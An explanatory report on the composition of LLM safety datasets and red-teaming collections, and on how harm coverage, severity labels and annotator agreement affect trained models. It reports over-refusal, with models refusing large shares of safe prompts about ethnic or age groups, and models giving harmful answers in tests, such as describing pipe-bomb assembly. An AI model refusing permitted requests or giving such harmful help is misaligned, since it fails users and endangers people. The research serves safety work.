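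Because of the focus on hate speech, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless portion of the dataset than in the helpful portion, so a model can learn to treat them as signs of danger. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 20% of safe prompts with the word "older" and 30% of those with the word "young".

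To test this explanation, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms.

| Model | Safe prompts refused: full data | Safe prompts refused: filtered | Unsafe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.74% | 23.18% | 61.24% | 49.18% |
| OPT 2.7B | 25.95% | 21.41% | 62.54% | 59.30% |
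| Pythia 2.8B | 16.00% | 17.17% | 44.24% | 39.34% |

The filter reduced over-refusal in two of the three models, so the identity terms seem to explain part of the problem. The filter also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, and Chehbouni and colleagues don't present it as a remedy.

They object more broadly to grouping privacy leaks, slurs and violent crime under the single label "harmful", and recommend handling each problem separately with suitable expertise. The case for labelling the harms separately is strong, since without labels nobody can check the balance between them or give severe harms more weight. It is less clear that a model also needs a separate dataset for each harm, because the audit didn't train any models that way.

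Bai and colleagues had already identified that conversations tended to get worse because workers always continued with the more harmful reply, which left few examples of good behaviour in the data. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead. The dataset still became a standard resource, and by the time of the audit, developers had used it to train more than 200 models. Of 100 prominent papers that cited the original work, fewer than half were about safety, so many of the dataset's users may have had little reason to ask which hazards it covered.

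### Ten prompts for every category

Later collections also covered hazards unevenly, even when their prompts came from researchers or language models instead of paid workers. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gathered 3,656 prompts from ten earlier safety test sets and used GPT-4 to sort them into 44 categories. Many prompts concerned hacking, fraud, sexual content or social stereotypes. Fewer concerned self-harm, crimes against animals or exposure of personal information, and self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud.

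The most common categories in these sets differ from those in Anthropic's data, where discrimination and hate speech came first. That would be expected if the mix depends on who writes the prompts. Pay per conversation can't explain the shortage of self-harm prompts in these sets, so better pay alone would probably not have fixed the shortage in Anthropic's data.

Xie and colleagues set a quota of ten prompts per category. After they removed duplicates and poor examples, many categories fell short. Nine researchers, each responsible for about five categories, adapted existing prompts and wrote new ones until all 44 categories had ten. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to earlier ones.

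A quota covers hazards that are missing from real traffic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, drew ten prompts about indiscriminate weapons from SORRY-Bench. The researchers also added 60 harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to reflect what users naturally ask, and none concerned such weapons.

But giving every category the same number of prompts doesn't account for severity. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in its single category for illegal manufacturing, which covers drugs, guns, bombs, and biological and nuclear weapons. It has 50 prompts across five other categories, which cover medical, financial, legal and governance advice and the operation of dangerous machinery. One of those 50 is a request for help with a property lease. The number of prompts about the worst hazards therefore depends on how finely the researchers divided hazards into categories. SORRY-Bench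 is also a test set, and ten prompts per category would be very few to train on.

### Hiring experts

Specialists can think of severe hazards that a crowdworker would miss, and can tell whether an answer would help someone cause harm. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with them. For GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. Scientists tested how well the later o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

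Ideally, each area of expert testing begins with a hypothesis about what might go wrong, who could be harmed and who might cause the harm. Testers record each prompt and answer, often with a hazard category, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. These records can include human judgements of severity, which Anthropic's data lacks. Developers can also extend a small set of expert prompts by having a model write variations, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E 3.

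Ahmad and colleagues warn that this kind of testing takes a lot of time and money and that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale, but they give no figures. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of their crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, about $1.54 per attack. Engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. To take invented rates, an expert who charged $150 an hour and wrote four good prompts in that time would cost $37.50 per prompt, about 24 times the crowdworker figure. At that price, 1,000 prompts would cost $37,500, which a large developer could easily afford, so money is probably not the main obstacle to a modest collection.

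Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a prompt that reliably draws out dangerous instructions is itself dangerous, and so is the answer. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict limits on access. Feffer and colleagues faced this problem in 2026, when some of their automated attacks produced usable detail about making a poison. They cut the published example short before the crucial steps and offered the full set of attacks and answers only on request, to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, had released their transcripts publicly in 2022. If experts' most useful prompts stay private, developers who rely on public data will have only the crowdworkers' mix of attacks, and outsiders won't be able to check how well the private sets cover severe hazards.

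The work can also distress people. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm even though a model had written the attacks. In Anthropic's project, reviewers rated how upset the task made them feel at an average of only 0.31 out of 4. But they could preview a conversation and skip it, and the survey was optional. People who had to work on child abuse or self-harm all day might respond very differently.

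None of these teams compared a model trained on experts' prompts with one trained on crowdworkers' prompts, so the case for experts rests on reasoning about who can write the prompts and judge the answers. That reasoning is strongest for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, where an untrained person can't tell a working answer from a false one. For self-harm or trafficking, a lack of technical knowledge is less likely to be the main problem. Developers could probably get many more prompts about those harms by setting quotas, paying by the hour and supporting the workers, although they might still want clinicians or investigators to judge the answers.

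## Harm categories and severity labels: BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

Anthropic's preference pairs have no labels for the type of harm, but researchers at Peking University built two datasets that do. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts answers into 14 harm categories and ranks them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 categories and adds three levels of severity.

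| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Question-answer pairs | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Preference pairs | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | 3 |

The harm labels apply to a question-answer pair, which is a prompt and one answer taken together. The larger release of BeaverTails is called BeaverTails-330k because an average of 3.34 people labelled each of its 99,734 pairs, giving about 333,000 annotations.

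### Where the prompts came from

Most of the difference in coverage between the two datasets probably comes from their prompts. For BeaverTails, Ji, Liu and colleagues took the opening questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations and added prompts from a collection made to test Chinese language models. Alpaca-7B, an early open model with little safety training, generated several answers to each prompt.

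BeaverTails therefore inherited many of the topics that Anthropic's crowdworkers chose. Ji, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented compared with categories such as violence. Both were also among the less common tags in the sample of attacks that Ganguli and colleagues reviewed.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji, Hong and colleagues had models write most of the prompts, one harm category at a time. They prepared 30 example questions for each category, spread over the three severity levels, along with guidelines on what a model should not help with. They instructed a model to write three new questions that broke those guidelines, in order of increasing harm. A model then added a backstory to some questions, such as the user's reason for asking.

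Alpaca3-70B generated 63.6% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored generated 14.0%. Ji, Hong and colleagues don't state where the other 22.4%, about 10,000 prompts, came from.

This method can produce prompts about a hazard that doesn't appear in chat logs. The variety of the prompts depends partly on the 570 starting examples and on what the two models learned in training. Ji, Hong and colleagues found that these prompts were more varied in meaning than those in BeaverTails, but they compared whole datasets, so the prompts within a single category could still be repetitive.

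### Fourteen categories and nineteen

Ji, Liu and colleagues introduced the 14 categories partly to fix their annotation process. At first, annotators judged in one step whether a question-answer pair was safe and which answers were better, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. They then split the work into two stages, beginning with a yes-or-no question for each category. A pair counts as safe only if the annotator answers no to all 14. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

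The table matches each BeaverTails category with its nearest equivalents in PKU-SafeRLHF. The match is approximate.

| BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Insulting behaviour |
| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | Discriminatory behaviour |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Violence; physical harm |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | Economic crime; white-collar crime; cybercrime; copyright |
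| Privacy violation | Privacy violation |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Drugs |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | Mental manipulation |
| Sexually explicit and adult content | Sexual content |
| Terrorism, organised crime | National security; public order; human trafficking |
| Self-harm | Psychological harm |
| Animal abuse | Animal abuse |
| Child abuse | No separate category |
| Controversial topics, politics | No separate category |
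| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | No separate category |
| No separate category | Public health; environmental damage |

Some categories mix hazards of very different severity. The BeaverTails handbook puts marijuana, laughing gas, ivory and illegal firearms in the same category, and lists hacking beside stealing a neighbour's dog. PKU-SafeRLHF's examples under public health include both releasing a virus that causes a pandemic and cooking with stale ingredients. Neither dataset has a category for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. PKU-SafeRLHF's list of categories, though longer, also lacks separate ones for terrorism, self-harm and child abuse, which makes those hazards harder to count.

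Even so, the labels cover harms that OpenAI's moderation classifier largely misses. When Ji, Hong and colleagues ran a version of that classifier on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it flagged only 5% of the unsafe ones. OpenAI's classifier is also the main source of the counts for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The 19 categories also differ greatly in size. The conference version of *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.296 between the labels for mental manipulation and cybercrime. Two yes-or-no labels can be that negatively correlated only if at least one of them applies to 23% or more of the pairs. If the categories were equal in size, each would apply to about 5% of the pairs, or somewhat more because a pair can have several labels. Ji, Hong and colleagues plan to add data to underrepresented categories, but don't say which ones.

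### Three levels of severity

Ji, Hong and colleagues based their severity scale on age ratings for films, television and video games, on US emergency-management guidance, and especially on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how dangerous a model's abilities are. The scale combines the impact of a harm with the response it would require.

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Share of unsafe pairs | Number of pairs |
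|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small, limited effect on society; no law broken | Simple personal measures | 13.5% | 16,000–19,000 |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, including death; possibly illegal; usually no severe long-term effects | Government or professional help | 72.5% | 88,000–104,000 |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or extreme economic or environmental damage | National or international resources | 14% | 17,000–20,000 |

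The shares come from the 2025 version. The estimated numbers allow for between 46% and 54% of the 265,200 pairs being unsafe.

PKU-SafeRLHF thus contains many more examples of severe harm than a random sample of chatbot traffic would, but they come from a smaller number of prompts. With about six answers per prompt on average, 17,000 severe pairs could come from as few as 2,900 prompts.

Those pairs also cover a wide range of harms. Ji, Hong and colleagues list examples of severe harm for every category except copyright, including a global pandemic, a leak of millions of personal records, and large-scale bribery that affects how a country is run. Readers therefore can't tell from the total of 17,000 whether the dataset has thousands of pairs about biological weapons or almost none. A developer can narrow the search by combining the two labels, for example by selecting severe pairs about public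 health, but would then have to read those pairs to separate deliberate attacks from polluted water.

"Severe" on this scale mostly means that the harm affects many people. A murder counts as moderate, as does psychological harm that could lead to suicide. The abuse of a single child would presumably be moderate too, because severe harm has to affect a group. A developer who kept only the severe pairs would lose most examples of these harms.

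The three levels also rank harms by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than another. A harm 10 times as bad as a common one and a harm 10,000 times as bad could both be labeled "severe", so the levels can't serve as the severity term in the earlier risk formula.

### One request through the labelling

Suppose someone asks how to stop a neighbour's pumpkin from winning the village show. One answer is to tell the judges, falsely, that the neighbour bought it in a shop. Another is to grow a bigger pumpkin.

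In BeaverTails, an annotator would probably flag the first answer as non-violent unethical behaviour, which includes deception, and so mark it unsafe. The second answer, growing a bigger pumpkin, raises none of the 14 harms, so it is safe. The handbook requires every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness, so the second answer ranks higher. For helpfulness, the handbook tells annotators to disregard law and morality and consider only whether the answer gets the job done, so the lie might well rank higher.

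The two answers would then form two preference pairs with opposite orders. Keeping the orders separate lets the Safe RLHF method reward helpfulness while limiting harm. Ji, Liu and colleagues tested whether the separation helped by training Alpaca-7B in several ways and having GPT-4 compare each version with the original model. For harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on separate rankings in 82.57% of comparisons, and a model trained on a single ranking that combined both qualities in 68.64%. The two models also differed in training method.

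In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 would suggest labels and a human annotator would make the final decision. The false story would probably count as mental manipulation with minor harm, because the neighbour could clear it up by showing the judges the pumpkin patch. An answer that recommended breaking into the neighbour's shed would probably count as moderate harm, because breaking in is illegal. The safe answer would get no severity level. The same prompt can therefore appear in the dataset with answers labelled safe, minor or moderate.

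### What the severity labels measure

Grading the answer makes sense for judging how a model behaved, but the resulting labels are a poor guide to how dangerous the requests are. If someone asks how to poison a city's water supply and the model gives a confused reply with no usable detail, an annotator could reasonably grade that reply as minor, or even safe. A developer who searched for dangerous requests by severity label would then miss this one.

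The prompt-writing models had to produce one question at each severity level, yet 72.5% of unsafe question-answer pairs are labeled moderate. This could be partly because some severe requests got weak answers, and partly because the moderate level is broad. Small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote all the answers, and a more capable model could give much more dangerous answers to the same prompts.

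*MME-Safety* (2026), a test set for models that read images and text, grades the intent behind a request from 0 to 10 and gives a disguised request the same score as a plain one with the same aim. PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, grades only the answers. Developers need grades for answers to train a model to avoid the worst ones, but they need grades for intent to check coverage.

Published examples from PKU-SafeRLHF also depart from its rules. One answer in the annotation handbook advises luring a schoolmate into an alley and beating him with an iron rod. The handbook grades this as minor harm, even though minor harm is supposed to break no law. In another example, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both answers describe deceptive emails only in general terms, as an office security course would, yet both are labeled "severe". The annotators seem to have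 based these labels more on the request than on the answers.

In the second example, the harmlessness label still favours one of the two answers, so training on that pair would reward a model for giving slightly less help with a severe crime.

Technical hazards are harder still to grade. PKU-SafeRLHF's 28 annotators had experience in labelling text, not in chemistry or biology. Its handbook classes questions as "unmarkable" if they require expert knowledge of coding, finance, computer science or physics, and annotators could withdraw unsuitable items. If they applied this rule to harmful prompts, they would have removed some of the most technical hazards from the dataset. Ji, Hong and colleagues don't report how many items annotators withdrew. They acknowledge in the 2025 version that specialised fields involve risks outside the 19 categories and that experts should help expand the dataset.

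*CourtGuard* (2026) judged PKU-SafeRLHF's answers by a stricter policy, and some labels changed, mainly where an answer gave relevant facts in a neutral tone. Annotators had treated these answers as safe, but someone could still use the facts to cause harm.

### How far annotators agree

BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless and 62.39% on which was more helpful. Random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Much of the harmlessness ranking is therefore noisy, at least when both answers are safe or both are unsafe.

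For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji, Hong and colleagues report higher agreement, between 82.3% and 88.2%, among GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality checkers, project managers and researchers. Annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions before they decided, which probably raised agreement. The figures also don't separate severity from the other labels. Chance agreement on severity would be high because one level dominates. Two people who assigned the three levels at random, in the proportions found in the dataset, would agree on 56% of unsafe pairs.

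*DisaBench* (2026) suggests that people agree less about severity than about whether something is harmful. Four annotators rated prompts about disability, and their agreement score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.632 on harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 on aspects of severity. But they ranked whole categories in almost the same order, so a developer can probably rely more on the order of broad categories than on the severity grade of any single answer.

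Hiring experts doesn't always solve this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), clinicians with similar training rated the safety of a model's answers, and their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 usually considered the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and interviews showed that they were applying different clinical frameworks. Averaging their ratings would hide that disagreement without resolving it. Experts might agree more about a chemical hazard, because whether the instructions would work is largely a matter of fact.

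### Training with the labels

Ji, Hong and colleagues used the severity labels to train a classifier that sorts pairs into safe, minor, moderate and severe. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but it identified only 64% of severe pairs and 47% of minor ones, compared with 85% of moderate ones. The minor and severe levels had the least data, which may explain the gap, though these harms may also be harder to recognise. The classifier probably still flagged many of the misgraded severe pairs as unsafe, since it caught 94% of unsafe pairs when severity was ignored.

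The same team trained language models to give safer answers using the harmlessness rankings and a binary safe or unsafe label, but not the severity levels. In direct comparisons of harmlessness, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on BeaverTails between 86.5% and 92.3% of the time. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and annotation, so it's unclear which difference produced the gain. Ji, Hong and colleagues also don't break down the results by severity, so the gain could have come entirely from moderate harms.

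Category labels alone appear to be a weak substitute for severity. Ji, Liu and colleagues penalised answers using 14 classifiers, one for each BeaverTails category. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original for harmlessness in 59.07% of comparisons when the penalty was the average of the 14 scores, and in 64.50% when it was the highest score. With rankings, the figure was 82.57%. An answer that falls into several categories isn't necessarily worse than one that falls into a single category, so the number of categories is a misleading measure of harm.

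Researchers still use both datasets, often for purposes other than the original one. *Data for: Evol-Preference* (2025) is a preference dataset that extends BeaverTails. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses unsafe answers from both datasets as harmful training data to test a defence. Ji, Liu and colleagues had warned that someone could use BeaverTails to make a model harmful.

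*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses both datasets to train models to correct harmful answers. The paper relabels the data because its criteria differ from the datasets' criteria, and it keeps a PKU-SafeRLHF prompt only if one answer is safe and the other unsafe. That rule would discard the question about the government database, because both answers to it were unsafe. If small models complied every time with some severe requests, this filter would remove those requests from the training data, even if they were labelled carefully.

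## Failure rates in categories with little training data

Public preference datasets contain far more examples of some harms than of others. If this imbalance matters, a trained model should give harmful answers more often in categories where it saw few examples. A clean test would train the same model several times and change only the number of examples about one hazard. Most of the available evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing a trained model's behaviour across categories.

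### Categories below and above 5% of the data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) give the most useful breakdown in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They combined PKU-SafeRLHF with the single-turn part of Anthropic's data, had GPT-4o-mini judge every answer, and kept only pairs in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, while the dataset's own annotators marked only about half of all answers unsafe, so either GPT-4o-mini is much stricter or these pairs are an unusual subset.

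Kumar and colleagues trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, on about 7,400 pairs each. They used versions whose built-in safety training had already been removed, so that refusals would come mainly from the new data.

They compared ordinary DPO, which takes the pairs in random order, with a method they call Staged-Competence, which goes from easy pairs to hard ones. To measure difficulty, they have the untrained model answer each prompt and compare the meaning of its answer with the two answers in the pair:

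margin = similarity to the chosen answer − similarity to the rejected answer

A high margin means the model already answers much as it should, so the pair is easy. The method sorts all pairs by margin and splits them into three equal stages. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a slowing rate, so half the pairs are available a quarter of the way through. After each stage, the current model replaces the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison.

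The test prompts came from AdvBench, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench, three collections of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into categories and judged whether the models' answers were harmful. The last two columns give the share of answers judged harmful, pooled over the three models.

| Category | Test prompts | Training prompts | Harmful answers: ordinary DPO | Harmful answers: Staged-Competence |
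|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 17.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 24.8% | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 11.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 4.4% | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 3.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 7.6% | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud, deception | 6.4% | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 11.8% | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
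| Adult sexual content | 3.9% | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 3.9% | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 3.2% | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **All categories below 5% of training prompts** | 38.6% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| **All categories above 5% of training prompts** | 61.3% | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

With ordinary DPO, the models answered harmfully 29.7% of the time in categories with little training data and 16.5% of the time in the others. The easy-to-hard method reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues point out that the categories with little data improved most, which is true in percentage points (22.2 against 12.1). But both rates fell by about three quarters, so the method did little to close the relative gap between the categories.

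The catch-all category, "other", also distorts the comparison because it counts as well covered but has the highest failure rate in the table. Without it, the failure rates for the well-covered categories drop to 13.8% under ordinary DPO and 2.3% under Staged-Competence. The gap between the well-covered categories and those with little training data is then wider under ordinary DPO than in the headline figures, and Staged-Competence reduces failures proportionally more in the well-covered categories.

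### Other explanations for the gap

Categories with little training data may be harder for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. Kumar and colleagues report that the models answered harmfully 73% to 94% of the time before training, depending on the model and test, but they don't break these rates down by category. If the models started out worse on fraud than on hate speech, some of the final difference would not be due to coverage.

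The cleaning step may also have left some categories with little training data. GPT-4o-mini judged the training answers against a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice fit that policy poorly, so the filter probably discarded many pairs about them and kept an unrepresentative selection. People also disagree about whether a campaign leaflet or a tip on a tax return is harmful. But a gap remains when these two categories and "other" are left out, with failure rates of 26.7% for the categories with little data and 13.8% for the well-covered ones.

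Child sexual abuse is an exception to the trend. It has the least training data, roughly 65 pairs, yet the models gave no harmful answers in this category of the test. They may have kept some ability to refuse such requests even after their safety training was removed, or the requests may be so easy to recognise that a few examples are enough. The category also has few test prompts, probably about two dozen, so a model that passes all of them could still fail on more than 10% of similar ones.

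Kumar and colleagues also repeated Staged-Competence with half of the pairs, reducing the data across all categories together. The average harmful response rate over the three tests rose from 4.0% to 46.0% on the Qwen model, but only from 11.4% to 12.3% on the Llama model. These are single training runs, but they suggest that the number of pairs needed can differ greatly between models, so a fixed cutoff such as 5% is arbitrary.

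More pairs don't help if they repeat the same prompts or are badly labeled. Kumar and colleagues also built a set of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, about four times as many, but drawn from only 4,617 prompts. After ordinary DPO on this set, the Llama model answered harmfully 72.2% of the time, compared with 23.6% after training on the smaller, cleaner set. The model also ranked only 63% of held-out pairs correctly, which suggests noisy labels as well as repetition.

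The gap may be much smaller in practice for developers who start from a model that already has safety training. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original releases of the three models, with their safety training intact, the harmful response rate was at most 6.7% on any test, even with ordinary DPO.

Together, these results make it likely that thin coverage contributes to unsafe behaviour in models that have to learn safety from scratch, but they don't show how much of the 13-point gap it causes.

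### A weak category with plenty of data

A model can also stay weak in a category that its training data covers well. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, tested models trained on data from the PKU-SafeRLHF project. They gave each model 4,488 harmful prompts, 68 from each of 66 narrow categories, and grouped the results into 16 broader categories. One model was trained with SACPO, which applies DPO twice, first for helpfulness and then for safety.

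The table shows the share of answers that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, considered safe. TSDI is a method that Tran and colleagues propose.

| Category | Before preference training | SACPO | TSDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 29.9% | 55.9% | 76.5% |
| Privacy infringement | 22.8% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 23.5% | 95.6% | 99.3% |
| Security threats | 29.4% | 88.2% | 97.4% |
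| Average of all 16 categories | 46.5% | 91.6% | 96.9% |

SACPO's average is good, but the model fails almost half the time on adult content, its lowest-scoring category. The next-lowest category scores 88.2%. A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, rated more responses as safe, but adult content still scored lowest.

Tran and colleagues found no cause in the data for the model's weakness on adult content. PKU-SafeRLHF has about as many examples of adult content as of other categories, and the labels are no worse. The model's initial scores don't explain the weakness either, since they were lower on privacy and manipulation, where it improved far more. Tran and colleagues suggest that some categories may be harder to align, and that training on one category may affect others.

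Disagreement about what counts as harmful could partly explain these failure rates. In one published example, a user asks how the model feels about sexual bondage, and SACPO's model gives a non-graphic reply that stresses consent and trust. Annotators could reasonably consider it harmless, but a strict classifier would reject it. More examples with the same labels would not resolve that disagreement.

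Stronger safety training raised the adult-content score but made the model less helpful. Tran and colleagues found that the training made words such as "sorry" and "cannot" more likely at the start of an answer, even when the prompt was a string of random words. The TSDI method measures this shift on 500 random sequences, separately for each of the first 20 positions in an answer, and subtracts it when the model replies to a real prompt. For a strongly trained model, this raised its helpfulness win rate against the starting model from 59% to 67%, while safety stayed high.

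Tran and colleagues deleted 577 pairs, 2.14% of the total, in which MD-Judge rated the rejected answer much safer than the chosen one. Under identical settings, safety on adult content improved markedly, but helpfulness usually fell by about as much as it would have if stronger training on the full dataset had produced the same safety gain.

The most dangerous weakness may be in a category with a relatively high safety score. SACPO's model gave safe answers 88.2% of the time in the "security threats" category, but when asked how to make a pipe bomb, it described the ingredients and assembly. One such failure could do more damage than many overly frank replies about sex, but the scores count each unsafe answer equally.

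### Choosing examples within a fixed budget

A developer with a limited number of safety examples might divide them evenly among categories. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples. The safety examples were example answers, not preference pairs, and came from a pool of 2,483 whose prompts other researchers had adapted from Anthropic's red-team attacks.

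Pham and colleagues compared random selection with stratified sampling, which takes the same number of examples from each harm category. They also tried stratified sampling from only examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. A scoring model then graded answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random | Stratified | Stratified, refusals only |
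|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |

Stratified sampling helps most at 150 examples, where it lowers the score from 1.48 to 1.32. It makes almost no difference at 50 and 100, and none at 500. Even at 150, adding another 100 random examples helps more, lowering the score to 0.95. If the score falls steadily between 150 and 250 random examples, stratifying at 150 is worth about 30 extra random examples. Choosing refusals often made a bigger difference, especially at 100.

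The gain is modest and may not extend to the rare categories. Pham and colleagues report only the overall average, so the gain could have come entirely from common harms. The average also combines how often the model fails with how badly it fails. A score of 1.32 could mean that every answer is mildly harmful, or that a third of them are as harmful as the scale allows.

*STAR-1* is a set of 1,000 safety examples for models that reason before they answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, a written safety policy and had it answer each remaining request. GPT-4o graded the answers, and only 2,368 received full marks for safety, relevance and reasoning.

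To get from 2,368 to 1,000, Wang and colleagues gave each example a discard score:

discard score = share of examples from the same source × share in the same category

If 25% of the examples come from one source and 30% belong to one category, an example in both scores 0.075. An example scores zero if either share is below average. The procedure removes the example with the highest score, recalculates the shares and repeats.

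This protects small categories but can't enlarge them, so the final set is more even than the original but still unbalanced. Wang and colleagues explain that some categories had few high-quality examples to choose from. A strict quality filter can therefore leave few examples of the hazards for which good answers are hard to produce. The eight categories include one for intellectual property and one for self-harm, but none for chemical or biological weapons.

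Training on the 1,000 examples in *STAR-1* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 45.4% to 93.3%, compared with 70.6% after training on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples. Wang and colleagues' comparisons show that the policy-based reasoning and the quality filter matter. For example, training on 1,000 examples with middling grades produced only 83.9% safe answers. But they never trained on an unbalanced version of *STAR-1*, so it is unknown how much the category balancing added.

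### When more data stops helping

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) increased the safety data for ordinary DPO from 20,000 examples to 60,000. Both of their models became safer on all three tests, but the Llama 3 model's average score for general ability fell from 0.673 to 0.598. The researchers argue that more safety data doesn't necessarily make a model safer, but their main results support the narrower claim that adding it can reduce general ability.

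Their alternative used 14,000 safety examples and a modified form of DPO. Llama 3 trained this way gave safe answers to 90.2% of hard prompts from their own search app, compared with 77.6% when trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000 examples. It did slightly worse on BeaverTails and WildChat prompts, and it kept its general ability. Because the method and the data both changed, the comparison can't show that the mix of examples caused the difference.

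The experiments behind that mix are more informative about coverage. Tan and colleagues divided risky prompts into three types:

- **Explicit:** the prompt contains something dangerous or prohibited, but no malicious intent.
- **Implicit:** the intent is malicious, but nothing in the wording is dangerous by itself.
- **Mixed:** the prompt has both.

One study fixed the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and increased the explicit ones from zero to 100,000. This comes closer than the other studies to changing only one kind of example at a time, although each type spans many hazards. Using more than 3,000 implicit examples added little. Safety on explicit prompts kept rising as explicit examples increased, while safety on implicit prompts rose at first and then levelled off.

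Splitting the budget equally among categories would therefore waste part of it. A developer would do better to measure how quickly failures fall in each category as examples are added, then spend more on those where failures are still falling quickly and the harm is serious.

Some gaps may need something other than preference data. In all these experiments, safety on explicit prompts stayed below 90%, which Tan and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. Their example is acetaminophen, a common painkiller, and acetomorphine, another name for heroin. A model that hasn't learned the second word can't recognize that a request about it is dangerous. Letting the model look up information and review its own answer raised the score on explicit prompts from 72.9% to 90.1%. Rare chemical and biological hazards probably involve many such obscure names, so preference pairs about well-known substances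 may not help much.

### Natural proportions and missed hazards

Developers of a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe, also have to choose the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. One option is to use equal numbers. When Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese usage in *TWGuard*, they instead used a set of 18,134 prompts of which 7.18% were unsafe, to resemble real conversations with chatbots.

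The resulting guard wrongly flagged safe prompts 94.9% less often than the strongest competitor, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. A guard can therefore perform well without balanced classes, although much of the gain probably comes from training on local slang and political vocabulary.

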